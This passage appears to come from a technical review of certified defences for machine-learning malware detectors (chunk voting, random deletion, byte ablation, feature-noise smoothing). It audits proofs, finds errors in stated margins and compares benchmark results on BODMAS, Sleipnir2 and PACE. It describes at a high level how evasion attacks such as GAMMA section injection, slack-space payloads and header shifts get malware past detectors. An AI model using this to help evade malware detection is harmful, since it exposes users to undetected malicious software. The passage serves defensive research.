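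| Chunk | Content after the attack | Vote before | Worst vote after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 old bytes | malicious | malicious |
| Second | 50 old bytes, 50 new bytes | malicious | harmless |
| Third | 50 new bytes, zeros | – | harmless |

The harmless label now wins by 2 to 1, although the theorem guarantees that the verdict cannot change.

The altered second chunk can reduce the lead by two votes, but the condition allows for only one. The proof correctly establishes that each label's count changes by at most ⌈p/z⌉ + 1, but it then treats a lead of that size as enough, even though one count can fall while the other rises. The new chunks reduce the lead by at most ⌈p/z⌉ votes and the altered chunk by two, so a lead of ⌈p/z⌉ + 2 is sufficient, one vote more than the theorem requires. DRSM is not affected, because Saha and colleagues require the full lead of 2t for appended bytes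 too.

The error seems to have gone unnoticed. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 malware detectors, shares three authors with the 2024 paper and still cites it as a preprint, describing its certificates without mentioning a correction.

The corrected count also works in reverse, for a defender who receives a file that someone may have lengthened. If the vote on the received file is harmless with a lead of at least ⌈p/z⌉ + 3, and at most p bytes were appended, the smoothed classifier would also have labeled the original harmless.

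### Padding the sections to keep the other chunks in place

DRSM's stated threat model allows the attacker to insert one contiguous block, but DRSM's windows start at fixed positions, so a single inserted byte shifts the content of every later window. The certificate therefore holds only for overwritten and appended bytes. In an appendix, Saha and colleagues suggest that such a shift may explain the success of an attack that lengthens the headers, and propose a separate classifier for each section as a remedy. They expect that using section boundaries would require disassembling the file first.

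Gibert and colleagues avoid disassembly by padding the file before cutting it. The defender adds zero bytes to the headers and to each section until each length is a multiple of the chunk size, so every section begins on a new chunk. If the attacker enlarges one section, the other sections still produce the same chunks at new positions in the file, and the vote does not depend on chunk order.

The proof covers payloads placed at the end of an existing section, between sections, in a new section or after the last section. It doesn't cover insertions in the middle of a section, which shift the rest of that section, or in the middle of the headers. The padding still protects the other sections in both excluded cases. Headers usually fill only a few chunks, so shifting them affects few votes beyond those the payload affects.

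A payload that starts on a fresh chunk avoids the 150-byte problem, because it changes no existing chunk and reduces the lead by at most ⌈p/z⌉. A payload starts on a fresh chunk if it is in a new section or is appended to a file that had no data after its last section. The problem arises when the payload continues a partly filled chunk, either at the end of a section whose length is not a multiple of z or after data that already follows the last section.

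The theorem compares two files that differ only in the payload. But an attacker who adds a section must also write an entry for it in the section table, the list in the headers that gives each section's position and size. An attacker who enlarges a section must change its recorded size and often the recorded positions of the sections after it. At least one header chunk therefore changes, which can reduce the lead by two more votes. For a new section, the total loss can then reach ⌈p/z⌉ + 2, again one more than the theorem allows. Of the four permitted insertion points, only plain appending to a file without trailing data requires no header edit and leaves the stated condition sound.

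### When the attacker writes the section table

The padding step reads each section's start and end from the section table, which the attacker can edit. The certificate assumes that the defender finds the same boundaries for every section the attacker left alone. Suppose the attacker changes one header field so that the defender's software places the start of the code section one byte too late, while Windows still loads the section from the right place. Every chunk of the code section then shifts by one byte. The certificate would count one or two altered header chunks, when thousands of chunks could have changed.

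Gibert and colleagues do not discuss this case. Whether an attacker can produce it depends on the software that reads the table, but different programs do sometimes interpret the same Windows program file differently. Nisi and colleagues studied these discrepancies, and their study led to one of the attacks that Saha and colleagues test. A defender could read the table just as Windows does, or reject files with irregular entries.

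With 512-byte chunks, the defender might also not need the table. Sections usually start at multiples of 512 bytes (4,096 at most in the test programs of Ponte and colleagues), so most of them begin on a chunk boundary and padding adds nothing. An attacker who inserts content ahead of them has to move them by a multiple of 512 bytes, which keeps their chunks intact. For larger chunks, the defender needs the padding step, which relies on the table.

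### Certified accuracy on BODMAS

Gibert and colleagues evaluated the vote on BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020. They kept only files of up to 1 MB, which left 37,742 malicious and 39,360 harmless programs, and tested on the most recent ones. MalConv's clean accuracy was 96.1% with 512-byte chunks and 97.0% without smoothing. The certified accuracies below are for the 512-byte model, and the sizes are percentages of each file's original length.

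| Size of the change | Certified accuracy, overwritten block | Certified accuracy, added payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36% | 95.83% |
| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 93.68% |
| 30% | 80.46% | 91.57% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
| 80% | 0% | 65.08% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.06% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

The zeros follow from the formulas. A block half as long as the file can touch more than half of the chunks, and a payload as long as the file can add as many votes as the file had. Certification at a payload of 90% requires a lead of more than 90% of all the votes, so for 43% of the test programs, at least 95% of the chunks voted for the correct label.

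The right-hand column uses the margin that is one vote short, but the effect is modest at this chunk size. For a file with at least ten chunks, requiring one extra vote is no stricter than requiring robustness to a payload larger by 10% of the file. Certified accuracy at a 60% payload is 81.78%, so apart from programs under about 5 KB, correcting the margin would leave the figure for a 50% payload between 81.78% and 85.57%. Counting the header edits would lower it somewhat further.

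Gibert and colleagues report that MalConvGCT, a larger relative of MalConv, reaches 93.26% clean accuracy and 95.10% certified accuracy at a 1% payload when using 4,096-byte chunks. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Giving the payload as a share of the file also makes the guarantee look more uniform than it is, because an attacker can append a given amount of data to a small program about as easily as to a large one. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that a payload as large as the program itself can defeat the vote, and for a 20 KB program that is only 20 KB.

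Ponte and colleagues found a larger loss of clean performance when they trained all their detectors on the same roughly 600,000 programs from 2017 and earlier. They measured the F1 score, which falls with both missed malware and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. MalConv scored 0.99, and both its fixed-size chunk version and its 12-window version, modelled on DRSM, scored 0.94. On programs from 2019 to 2022, plain MalConv fell to 0.52, the fixed-size version to 0.45 and the 12-window version to 0.56, so voting had no consistent effect on performance on newer programs. Both chunk versions ran at least as fast as plain MalConv on an ordinary processor, unlike in Gibert and colleagues' measurements.

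Ponte and colleagues adjusted the other detectors to a false alarm rate of 1% but left the chunk detectors at a simple majority, because they were concerned that another threshold might invalidate the certificates. But the counting argument also works with other thresholds. If a quarter of the votes were enough to call a file malicious, a unanimous malicious vote would survive changes to three quarters of the chunks, or an appended payload three times as long as the file. However, a harmless program would then raise an alarm as soon as a quarter of its chunks looked malicious, so the base classifier would have to be much stricter about calling a single chunk malicious. Huang and colleagues made the same trade-off for random deletion.

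### Certified accuracy of DRSM

Saha and colleagues tested DRSM on PACE, a collection they assembled in August 2022. It contains about 15,500 harmless programs, mostly from download sites such as SourceForge and CNET, and as many malicious ones from VirusShare. Plain MalConv reached 98.6% clean accuracy on the test files. In the table below, the fourth column gives the certified accuracy against one overwritten block no longer than a window, and the last column gives it against a 200 KB block.

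| Windows | Window size | Clean accuracy | Certified, one-window block | Certified, 200 KB block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.9% | 46.2% | 32.9% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 102 KB | 91.2% | 52.7% | 47.1% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% | 45.1% |

Saha and colleagues report certified accuracy of 37% to 64% against a 200 KB change in their main text, but 12% to 47% in the detailed appendix results, which the last column uses. For a 500 KB block, no version of DRSM certifies more than about 24% of the test files.

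These are far lower than the BODMAS figures, and file size probably explains much of the difference. Even the smallest overwritten block counts as touching two chunks, so a malicious file needs a lead of at least four votes, and hence at least four chunks. Saha and colleagues don't count chunks that hold only padding, so a malicious program must be longer than 1.5 MB to get any certificate with four chunks, and longer than 256 KB with 24. A harmless program needs a lead of five votes, so DRSM-4 cannot certify one.

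### Chunk size and file size

The same limit applies to Gibert and colleagues' smaller chunks, but at a much lower file size. A malicious program must be larger than 1,536 bytes to get a certificate with 512-byte chunks, and larger than 12,288 bytes with 4,096-byte chunks. In their example, a 10,000-byte program is split into three chunks of up to 4,096 bytes, and a block that straddles two of the chunks can overturn a unanimous vote.

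Smaller chunks mostly gave higher certified accuracy on BODMAS. For a block covering 40% of the file, MalConv reached 62.5% with 512-byte chunks and 49.1% with 4,096-byte chunks. But MalConvGCT did best with 1,024-byte chunks, at 65.8%, and MalConv did worse with 1,024-byte chunks than with 2,048-byte ones. MalConv did worse because its clean accuracy was lowest with 1,024-byte chunks, at 92.9%.

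In DRSM, smaller chunks reduced clean accuracy. Saha and colleagues explain that a smaller window is less likely to contain enough malicious features for a stable prediction. Yet 512-byte chunks, about 170 times smaller than the windows of DRSM-24, lowered MalConv's clean accuracy on BODMAS by less than one percentage point. The two experiments used different programs and training procedures, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of chunk size. One likely reason for the small loss is that smaller chunks produce more votes. A 1 MB file gets 12 votes from DRSM-24 and 2,048 with 512-byte chunks, and many weak votes can still produce a reliable majority if their errors are not too strongly correlated.

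Another variant scales the chunk size with the length of the file. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert Llauradó, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a practical defence. As Ponte and colleagues describe it, each chunk covers a set share of the file, for example 10%, and the defender takes the chunks in sequence or from random positions. A small program therefore gets as many votes as a large one. But appending a few bytes lengthens every chunk and moves its boundaries, so the counting argument gives no certificate against appended content.

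### A 1 MB program under both methods

The table compares the largest changes that the two methods certify for a malicious 1 MB program with no data after its last section, when the vote is unanimous. The chunk vote uses 512-byte chunks. The deletion rate is 99.5%, and the vote share is exact.

| What the attacker does | Chunk vote | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites one contiguous block | 523,776 bytes | 138 bytes |
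| Overwrites bytes at any positions | 1,024 bytes | 138 bytes |
| Appends bytes at the end | 1,048,576 bytes | 138 bytes |
| Inserts bytes at any positions | possibly none | 138 bytes |

The first and third rows show how much the contiguity assumption strengthens the certificate. The advantage remains when some chunks disagree. If only 90% vote malicious, the certificate still covers an overwritten block of about 419,000 bytes.

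The second row is less favourable to the chunk vote than it appears, because a base classifier sees only 512 bytes in a chunk but about 5,000 in a random remnant at this deletion rate. If random deletion also left 512 bytes on average, its ceiling would be 1,419 edits. So with the same amount of data per vote, the two methods protect about equally well against scattered substitutions, though a chunk keeps whole runs of instructions together and a remnant does not.

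In the last row, the chunk vote can fail after a single edit. Suppose the program's code section fills 1,500 of the 2,048 chunks and the attacker inserts one byte near its beginning. The insertion shifts the content of every later chunk in the section by one byte, so only about 548 votes are certain to stay malicious. Padding confines the shift to that section, so the verdict would be safe if the section filled only 600 chunks. The attacker also has to repair the references that the shift breaks, but the certificate cannot rely on that. Random deletion counts the same insertion as one edit out of 138.

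## What happened when smoothed malware detectors were attacked

The certificates for program files cover at most a few hundred scattered bytes, or one contiguous block no larger than the file itself. Attackers can exceed both limits. The detector may still classify the file correctly, but only an experiment can show that, and the result holds only for the attacks tested. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, Gibert and colleagues, and Ponte and colleagues, chunk voting withstood payloads that were small compared with the file, random deletion gave mixed results, and very large payloads of harmless content got past both.

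### Where the attacks change a file, and by how much

An attacker has to change the detector's input without breaking the program, so the published attacks use places that Windows ignores or create new ones. The table lists six of these attacks. The sizes are median edit distances that Huang and colleagues measured on 500 attacked files from Sleipnir2, except for the header shift, whose size Gibert and colleagues chose themselves. The last two columns assume a unanimous vote on a program of 250,000 bytes, about the typical length in Sleipnir2. Random deletion at a 99.5% rate then covers 138 edits, and a vote over 512-byte chunks covers an overwritten block of about 124,000 bytes or about 249,000 appended bytes.

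| Attack | What it changes | Bytes changed | Within the limit of random deletion? | Within the limit of the chunk vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField | Header fields that do not affect execution, such as section names | 17 | yes | yes |
| HDOS | An old part of the header that modern Windows does not use | 58 | yes | yes |
| Shift | New space between the headers and the first section | 1,024 to 4,096 | no | yes |
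| Disp | Program code, which moves to a new section and leaves do-nothing instructions behind | 17,200 | no | depends on how many chunks it touches |
| Slack | Slack space and data after the last section | 34,700 | no | yes, even in dozens of blocks |
| GAMMA | New sections copied from harmless programs | 2,100,000 | no | no |

These sizes are the number of bytes each attack changed, which may be more than it needed, because Huang and colleagues set no limit on edits. Even so, most attacks in the table change at least seven times as many bytes as random deletion can certify. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes this as a general problem, since most methods with guaranteed robustness assume a small change.

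### Attacking a detector that votes at random

An attacker also has to choose what to write into the available space. An attacker who has the network's parameters can compute a gradient, which shows how small changes to the network's input would raise or lower the malicious score. Without the parameters, attackers usually run a genetic algorithm, which creates a set of altered files, keeps those with the lowest malicious scores, recombines and mutates them, and repeats.

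RS-Del interferes with gradient attacks in two ways. MalConv converts each byte into a short list of numbers called an embedding, and gradient attacks adjust those numbers. RS-Del deletes random bytes before this step, so the attack has no fixed set of embeddings to adjust. RS-Del also counts yes-or-no votes, and a tiny change in the input usually leaves them all the same, so the gradient is zero.

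Huang and colleagues got around both obstacles. They embedded the whole file first and then deleted embeddings instead of bytes, which gives the rest of the network exactly the same input. They also averaged the base classifier's scores over the remnants instead of counting votes, following earlier work by Salman and colleagues. These changes give the attack a usable gradient, although it is the gradient of an approximation to the vote.

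Gibert and colleagues replaced the gradient with a genetic algorithm in every attack. They acknowledge that the genetic algorithm is less effective than the gradient for payloads in slack space and at the end of the file. Their detection rates may therefore be higher than they would be against a stronger attacker.

### RS-Del against its designers' own attacks

Huang and colleagues tested six attacks, counting Disp twice because they ran it both with and without access to the network's parameters. They attacked 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed, repeated each attack five times, and counted a success if any attempt made the detector call the file harmless. The smoothed detector, RS-Del, took a vote over 100 remnants at a deletion rate of 97%. They also ran transfer attacks, preparing files against the undefended MalConv and then submitting them to RS-Del.

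The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower numbers are better for the defender.

| Attack | Sleipnir2, undefended | Sleipnir2, RS-Del direct | Sleipnir2, RS-Del transfer | VTFeed, undefended | VTFeed, RS-Del direct | VTFeed, RS-Del transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disp, with parameters | 73.8 | 56.7 | 0.4 | 94.1 | 74.5 | 0 |
| Disp, without parameters | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 10.9 | 0 | 0 |
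| Slack | 57.9 | 85.3 | 2.9 | 96.0 | 43.9 | 1.0 |
| HDOS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HField | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| GAMMA | 99.2 | 54.1 | 99.6 | 76.2 | 100 | 100 |

Huang and colleagues report that four of the six attacks, both forms of Disp and the two header attacks, had their lowest success rates against RS-Del. Three of these rarely worked on the undefended detector either, and one of the three, HDOS, never did, so only the form of Disp that uses the network's parameters is a real test of the defence. RS-Del cut that attack's success rate by 20 percentage points on VTFeed and 17 on Sleipnir2. Huang and colleagues knew of no other defence against Disp, but the attack still got three quarters of the attacked VTFeed files past RS-Del.

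The success rates also leave out malware that the detector misses before any attack. At a 97% deletion rate, RS-Del's clean accuracy on VTFeed was 92.1%, with false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. It therefore missed roughly 15% of unaltered malware, compared with about 2% for the undefended detector. If the 100 attacked files are typical, RS-Del would detect about 22% of malware after the Disp attack and the undefended detector about 6%, a smaller benefit than the drop in success rates suggests.

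The effect of smoothing on Slack and GAMMA depended on the dataset. Smoothing made Slack more successful on Sleipnir2 and much less successful on VTFeed, but it made GAMMA less successful on Sleipnir2 and more successful on VTFeed. Huang and colleagues suggest that these attacks change so much of the file that they drown out the malicious signal. A typical Sleipnir2 program with 2.1 million bytes of harmless content added is about nine tenths harmless, and so is each copy left after random deletion.

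RS-Del's one favourable result against GAMMA was on Sleipnir2, where the direct attack succeeded for 54.1% of files, but files prepared against the undefended detector fooled RS-Del 99.6% of the time. An attacker can use whichever attack works better, so RS-Del gave no protection against GAMMA on either dataset. The direct search therefore missed changes that would have worked, possibly because a vote over 100 random remnants gives the genetic algorithm a noisy score to follow.

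Huang and colleagues also did not attack the model with the best certificate. The paper's headline radius of 128 bytes belongs to the model with a 99.5% deletion rate, but they attacked the one with a 97% rate, which certifies at most 22 bytes. They describe four of the six attacks as well beyond what they can certify. HDOS, with its median of 58 bytes, is also out of range for the model they attacked, so only HField is within it. Deletion leaves the 99.5% model with a sixth as many bytes to classify, and the attacks on the 97% model don't show whether that would help or hurt.

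### A byte-ablation defence without a certificate

Smoothing can also be a purely practical defence. In *Towards a Practical Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023) replaced each byte of a file, with 20% probability, with a placeholder. They classified several such versions with MalConv and took the majority label. They tried rates from 10% to 50% and chose 20% because it gave the highest accuracy on unaltered validation files.

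They calculated no certificate, and none is possible at this rate. An altered byte remains visible in 80% of the versions, so even a unanimous vote does not guarantee that the majority would survive a change to one byte. Any protection has to come from the network learning to rely less on particular bytes.

In the paper's own tests on BODMAS, the defence helped against all three attacks. When the attack added 4,096 bytes of new space after the headers, the defence detected 67.0% of the attacked files and plain MalConv detected 40.8%. When the attack added 100 harmless sections and used the stronger of two search settings, the rates were 78.8% and 36.2%. For the code-caves attack, which enlarges the gaps between sections and fills them, the rates were 81% and 14% on 100 files.

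Gibert and colleagues did not reproduce these results when they tested byte ablation again in 2024 with the same network, dataset, ablation rate and number of votes, but with 500 files for every attack. Byte ablation detected 25.2% of the files altered by the code-caves attack, only slightly more than the 22.2% for plain MalConv. Against GAMMA it detected 24.2%, slightly less than plain MalConv. The researchers had also trained new models and changed the search settings, and they don't explain which difference mattered. On a web page about the 2023 paper, they now say that the defence slightly increases robustness and that attacks with huge payloads bypass it.

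### Four detectors on the same 500 malicious files

The 2024 experiment is the most direct comparison of the kinds of smoothing. Gibert and colleagues used 500 malicious programs of up to 1 MB to attack four MalConv detectors, one undefended and the others using byte ablation, random deletion and the chunk vote. The table shows the percentage of files that each detector still caught. The last column is the percentage that the chunk vote both caught and certified against that attack. The combined attack in the last row makes space after the headers, enlarges the gaps between sections, adds five sections of harmless content and appends 10,000 bytes, then optimises the content with a genetic algorithm.

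| Attack | Undefended | Byte ablation | Random deletion | Chunk vote | Chunk vote, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 96.8 | – |
| 10,000 bytes in slack space and at the end | 85.0 | 90.0 | 73.8 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| 4,096 bytes after the headers | 35.6 | 49.2 | 77.2 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Ten harmless sections (GAMMA) | 26.2 | 24.2 | 91.8 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| Enlarged gaps between sections | 22.2 | 25.2 | 68.6 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
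| All combined | 33.0 | 25.0 | 66.0 | 85.2 | 81.6 |

The chunk vote did best in every attacked row, but its advantage varied with the network. Under the combined attack, AvastConv, a smaller byte-level network, detected 31.2% undefended and 79.2% with the chunk vote. MalConvGCT detected 81.0% undefended and 83.0% with the chunk vote, while byte ablation and random deletion lowered its detection to 75.2% and 66.8%.

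The certified column is stronger evidence than the others because it does not depend on how well anyone searched for attacks. Its numbers are probably slightly too high, because the condition for added content requires one vote too few and ignores the header edits. The difference between 81.6% and 85.2% is small, so the tests add little to what the counting argument already proves.

#### The deletion rate in the comparison

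The random-deletion column may not represent RS-Del. Gibert and colleagues write that they deleted each byte with probability 3%, as in the original paper. But Huang and colleagues report deletion rates between 90% and 99.9%, and ran their own attacks at 97%. Gibert and colleagues probably mistook the share of bytes that the 97% model keeps for the share it deletes.

The mistake may be only in the text. But if the researchers really deleted 3% of the bytes, any byte the attacker adds survives in 97% of the remnants, and the certified radius is zero even for a unanimous vote. Deletion smoothing needs a deletion rate of at least 50% to certify a single edit.

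The paper's timings suggest that the experiment did delete 3% of the bytes. On an ordinary processor, MalConvGCT took 0.058 seconds to classify a whole file and 1.33 seconds to vote over 20 remnants. The same vote took 0.27 seconds with MalConv, so creating the remnants took at most that long. MalConvGCT therefore took at least 0.053 seconds per remnant, almost as long as for a whole file. If 97% of the bytes had been deleted, each remnant should have taken far less time, unless the software padded the remnants back to full length.

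If so, the comparison shows that the chunk vote beats a vote over nearly complete copies of the file, but not how it compares with random deletion at the rates that produce certificates. The 91.8% detection under GAMMA also cannot be compared with Huang and colleagues' results for the same attack, because the deletion rates and payload sizes differ.

#### A small search

The genetic algorithm kept a population of 10 altered files and ran for at most 50 steps, so it tried roughly 500 versions of each program. In the combined attack, it had to choose values for more than 14,000 bytes within those attempts.

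The search evidently missed some successful attacks. An attacker with more places to write should do at least as well, and the combined attack includes the enlarged gaps between sections. But plain MalConv caught more files under the combined attack (33.0%) than when the gaps were the only change (22.2%). For plain MalConvGCT the figures were 81.0% and 62.6%. Detection by plain MalConvGCT also rose slightly, from 76.0% to 76.8%, when the space after the headers doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 bytes.

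A better search would probably lower the numbers for the undefended network, byte ablation and random deletion, perhaps by different amounts. It could not lower the chunk vote's 85.2% below the certified 81.6%, apart from the error in the margin.

### How harmless content outvotes the malware

The chunk vote can fail if an attacker adds a payload about as large as the file, because the added chunks can then outvote the original ones. The attacker can copy this content from harmless programs instead of searching for unusual bytes that confuse the network. The attack works more reliably when the base classifier is better at recognising harmless chunks.

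Gibert and colleagues found that detection fell sharply once the payload was as large as the original file. As they argue, the vote still forces attackers to add far more than the few hundred bytes that can fool other detectors. But size is a weak obstacle when a program can carry extra data without affecting how it runs.

Their GAMMA test did not cover this weakness. They limited the size of the added sections relative to the original program, and 93.4% of the files still had a certificate against the attack, so nearly all the payloads must have been smaller than the program. Huang and colleagues ran the same attack without a limit, and the median change was 2.1 million bytes, about eight times the length of a typical Sleipnir2 file. In a simple majority vote over the chunks of such a file, only about a tenth of the votes would come from the original program. The defender would have to lower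 the threshold for a malicious verdict to less than a tenth of the votes to catch it.

### Larger payloads in the 2026 benchmark

Ponte and colleagues included much larger payloads in their benchmark. They altered 5,000 malicious programs by rewriting part of the header, inserting up to 4,096 bytes after the headers, or adding 5 to 50 sections from harmless programs with no penalty on size. Each attack could query the detector up to 500 times. They plotted the detection rate against edit distance and took the area under the curve as a robustness score between 0 and 1. Because the curve extends to the largest change any attack made, megabyte payloads strongly affect the score.

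Attacking the smoothed detectors directly would have taken too much computing time, so the benchmark tested them only on files prepared to attack other models. Even with this advantage, they usually scored lower than the same detectors without smoothing. The benchmark also includes BBDnn, a network that reads only the first 102,400 bytes of a file.

| Base network | Undefended | Byte ablation | Random deletion | Chunk vote, fixed size | Chunk vote, 12 windows |
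|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| AvastConv | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

This looks like the opposite of the 2024 result, where the chunk vote clearly helped MalConv. Payload size probably explains most of the difference. The chunk vote works against payloads smaller than the file, which were most common in 2024, but fails against larger ones, which are most common here. BBDnn may score high because its input is short, so it never processes most of a large payload placed near the end of a file. AvastConv gains from smoothing, but it performed poorly even on unaltered files in this benchmark.

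Ponte and colleagues do not state the deletion rate, so it is unclear whether the random-deletion column still uses the 3% setting. The benchmark shares authors with the 2024 paper, so it is not an independent check, although they do not seem to have favoured their own method. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), a smoothed MalConv kept 98.56% accuracy when 10% of a file's bytes were corrupted and 94.76% under heavier corruption. But this experiment did not use the published evasion attacks, so it does not show how well the detector would resist an attacker who chooses the content. A demanding test would optimise directly against the vote with many more queries, use the rates that give certificates, and allow payloads larger than the file.

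### The time it takes to vote

Running the base classifier many times also slows detection. In the 2023 experiment, byte ablation took 3.38 seconds per file, compared with 0.016 seconds for plain MalConv. In 2024, on an ordinary processor, voting over 100 versions of a file took about 1.5 seconds with MalConv and over 7 seconds with MalConvGCT, for both byte ablation and random deletion. Gibert and colleagues cut the number of versions to 20, which reduced MalConv's time to under 0.3 seconds with almost no change in accuracy.

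Using fewer votes reduces the certified radius. If all 20 votes agree, the lower confidence bound at a 5% error rate is 86%, which certifies 89 edits instead of 138 at a 99.5% deletion rate. A small number of votes can therefore still give a guarantee if almost all of them agree.

Ponte and colleagues' published scores imply that random deletion with MalConv takes about 1.7 seconds per file, compared with 0.02 seconds for MalConv alone. Speed was one of four equally weighted parts of their ranking, and it largely explains why random deletion and byte ablation ranked worst. When they removed speed from the ranking, BBDnn with random deletion rose from 22nd place to 4th. The delay might be acceptable to a company that scans files on its own servers, but probably not to a laptop user waiting for a program to open.

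### Newer, packed and very long programs

Random deletion was no better than the chunk vote at slowing the decline that Ponte and colleagues measured on newer programs. With random deletion, MalConv's F1 score fell from 0.96 on test programs from the training period to 0.53 on programs from 2019 to 2022, where plain MalConv scored 0.52. Random deletion lowered BBDnn's score on newer programs from 0.67 to 0.58, and byte ablation lowered it to 0.52.

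The certificates remain mathematically valid for newer programs, but more of them may apply to wrong labels. Ponte and colleagues did not measure certified accuracy over time, so it is unknown how quickly the certificates become less useful.

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine that restores it when it runs. This rewrites nearly every byte, so the edit distance between the original and the packed version is close to the length of the file, which is more than any of the certificates covers. A chunk of compressed data also contains little that a base classifier can recognise. Ponte and colleagues excluded packed programs from their attack tests to avoid corrupting files. Gibert and colleagues and Huang and colleagues do not report separate results for packed programs, so the experiments don't show whether smoothing helps or harms detection of them.

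Gibert and colleagues excluded files larger than 1 MB, which removed about a third of the malicious programs in BODMAS and about half of the harmless ones. The attack results therefore don't cover large installers, where the malicious part may be a small fraction of the file.

Because Huang and colleagues cut files off at 2 MB, their detector ignores anything malicious beyond that point. If the defender makes this cut before deleting bytes, an attacker who inserts one byte near the beginning pushes another past the cut, so the insertion adds one byte and removes one, as a substitution does. The certificate's general formula remains valid because it already treats every edit as a substitution. The larger radii for attackers who can only insert or only delete no longer hold for a file that reaches the cut. With a 90% vote and a 99.5% deletion rate, they fall from 117 bytes for insertions and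 321 for deletions to 101 for both.

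## Smoothing extracted features instead of raw bytes

Many malware detectors classify a program from a fixed number of measurements, called features, that a separate tool extracts from the file, instead of from its raw bytes. EMBER, a widely used benchmark for Windows programs, defines 2,381 features, including the file's length, the share of its bytes with each of the 256 possible values, statistics on readable text, the number of sections, header fields, and the functions the program imports from Windows.

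Files of different lengths produce feature tables with the same columns, so positions no longer shift and smoothing methods designed for images seem to fit. However, the attacker edits the file itself, and one added block can change hundreds of features at once. Random deletion and chunk voting certify robustness to a number of edited bytes, whereas a feature certificate covers changes to the table up to a certain size, which leaves the task of working out which file edits stay within that limit.

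### Grouping, hiding and adding noise

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* combines ablation with random noise on the EMBER table. It divides the 2,381 features into about 48 groups of about 50 correlated features each. To create one variant of a file's table, the defender keeps a random 80% of the groups and sets every feature in the others to zero. The defender then adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. About 190 features receive noise, about 480 become zero, and the other 1,700 or so keep their exact values.

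Zero is an awkward placeholder for hidden features because it is also an ordinary value. A program whose import features are hidden looks the same as a program that imports nothing. Levine and Feizi's placeholder for hidden pixels avoids this confusion.

The base classifier is LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The paper trains one copy on unaltered tables and generates 15 variants of each malicious training file that this copy detects. It then trains a second copy on the original files and the variants. At test time, the defender runs the second copy on 50 variants of the file's table and takes the majority label.

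The certificate starts from the winning label's share of the 50 votes. The Wilson score interval, a standard approximation for estimated proportions, gives a lower bound p on the true share at 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is then

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The paper's example has 90 malicious votes out of 100. It puts p at about 0.78, and R comes to about 0.23. With 50 unanimous votes and σ = 0.3, R cannot exceed about 0.3.

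This radius is an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes over all features. It is not a count of bytes, features or groups, and its formula does not include the 20% of groups that the defender hides.

### Accuracy on altered programs

As in Sleipnir2, the two classes come from different sources. The malicious files are 26,452 programs from VirusShare, and the harmless ones come from Windows, GitHub and a public dataset. On the 20% of files held out for testing, the undefended classifier reached 99.75% accuracy and the smoothed one 99.81%. The paper describes a milder setting for this comparison, with five variants per file, 10% of groups hidden and a standard deviation of 0.15.

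The paper's realistic attack used PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's machine code without changing what the program does. The table shows the percentage of malicious test files each classifier caught.

| Malicious test files | Undefended | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.77 | 99.87 |
| Rewritten by PyMetaEngine | 99.80 | 99.86 |
| Rewritten, then noise in 10% of feature groups | 94.77 | 99.86 |
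| Rewritten, then noise in 40% of feature groups | 84.14 | 99.60 |

The rewriting alone had no effect on the undefended classifier, so smoothing had nothing to defend against. Detection fell only when the researchers also disturbed the feature table at random. The smoothed classifier had trained on such disturbances, and nobody had to produce a working program that matched the disturbed table. The paper concludes that metamorphic rewriting significantly degrades ordinary classifiers, but the second row of its results contradicts this.

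The paper repeated the experiment with MalConv, adding noise to the byte embeddings. Clean accuracy was 98.33%, compared with 98.70% for plain MalConv, but the share of malware missed rose from 0.7% to 2.9%.

The paper plots the radius of each rewritten malicious file under the four noise levels, on a scale that ends at 0.30. It does not report certified accuracy at any radius.

### The radius formula needs noise on every feature

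The formula for R comes from Cohen and colleagues, who proved it for independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every input coordinate. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* adds noise to only about 8% of the features, so the proof does not apply, and a small example shows that the guarantee can be false.

A decision tree might use one feature, the entropy of the file's readable text (a measure of how random the characters are). It calls a file malicious if the entropy is at most 5.05 and harmless otherwise. One malicious file has an entropy of 5.00.

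The tree receives exactly 5.00 in 72% of the variants and zero in 20%, and outputs "malicious" both times. In the remaining 8%, the value carries noise, which pushes it over the threshold a little less than half the time. The tree therefore labels about 96.5% of the variants malicious. If it labels 48 of the 50 sampled variants malicious, the formula gives a radius of about 0.2.

Now the attacker raises the value to 5.10, a distance of 0.1. The tree classifies all the variants with the exact value as "harmless", along with a little more than half of the noisy ones. Together these make up 76.5% of the vote, so the label changes even though 0.1 is well inside the certified radius.

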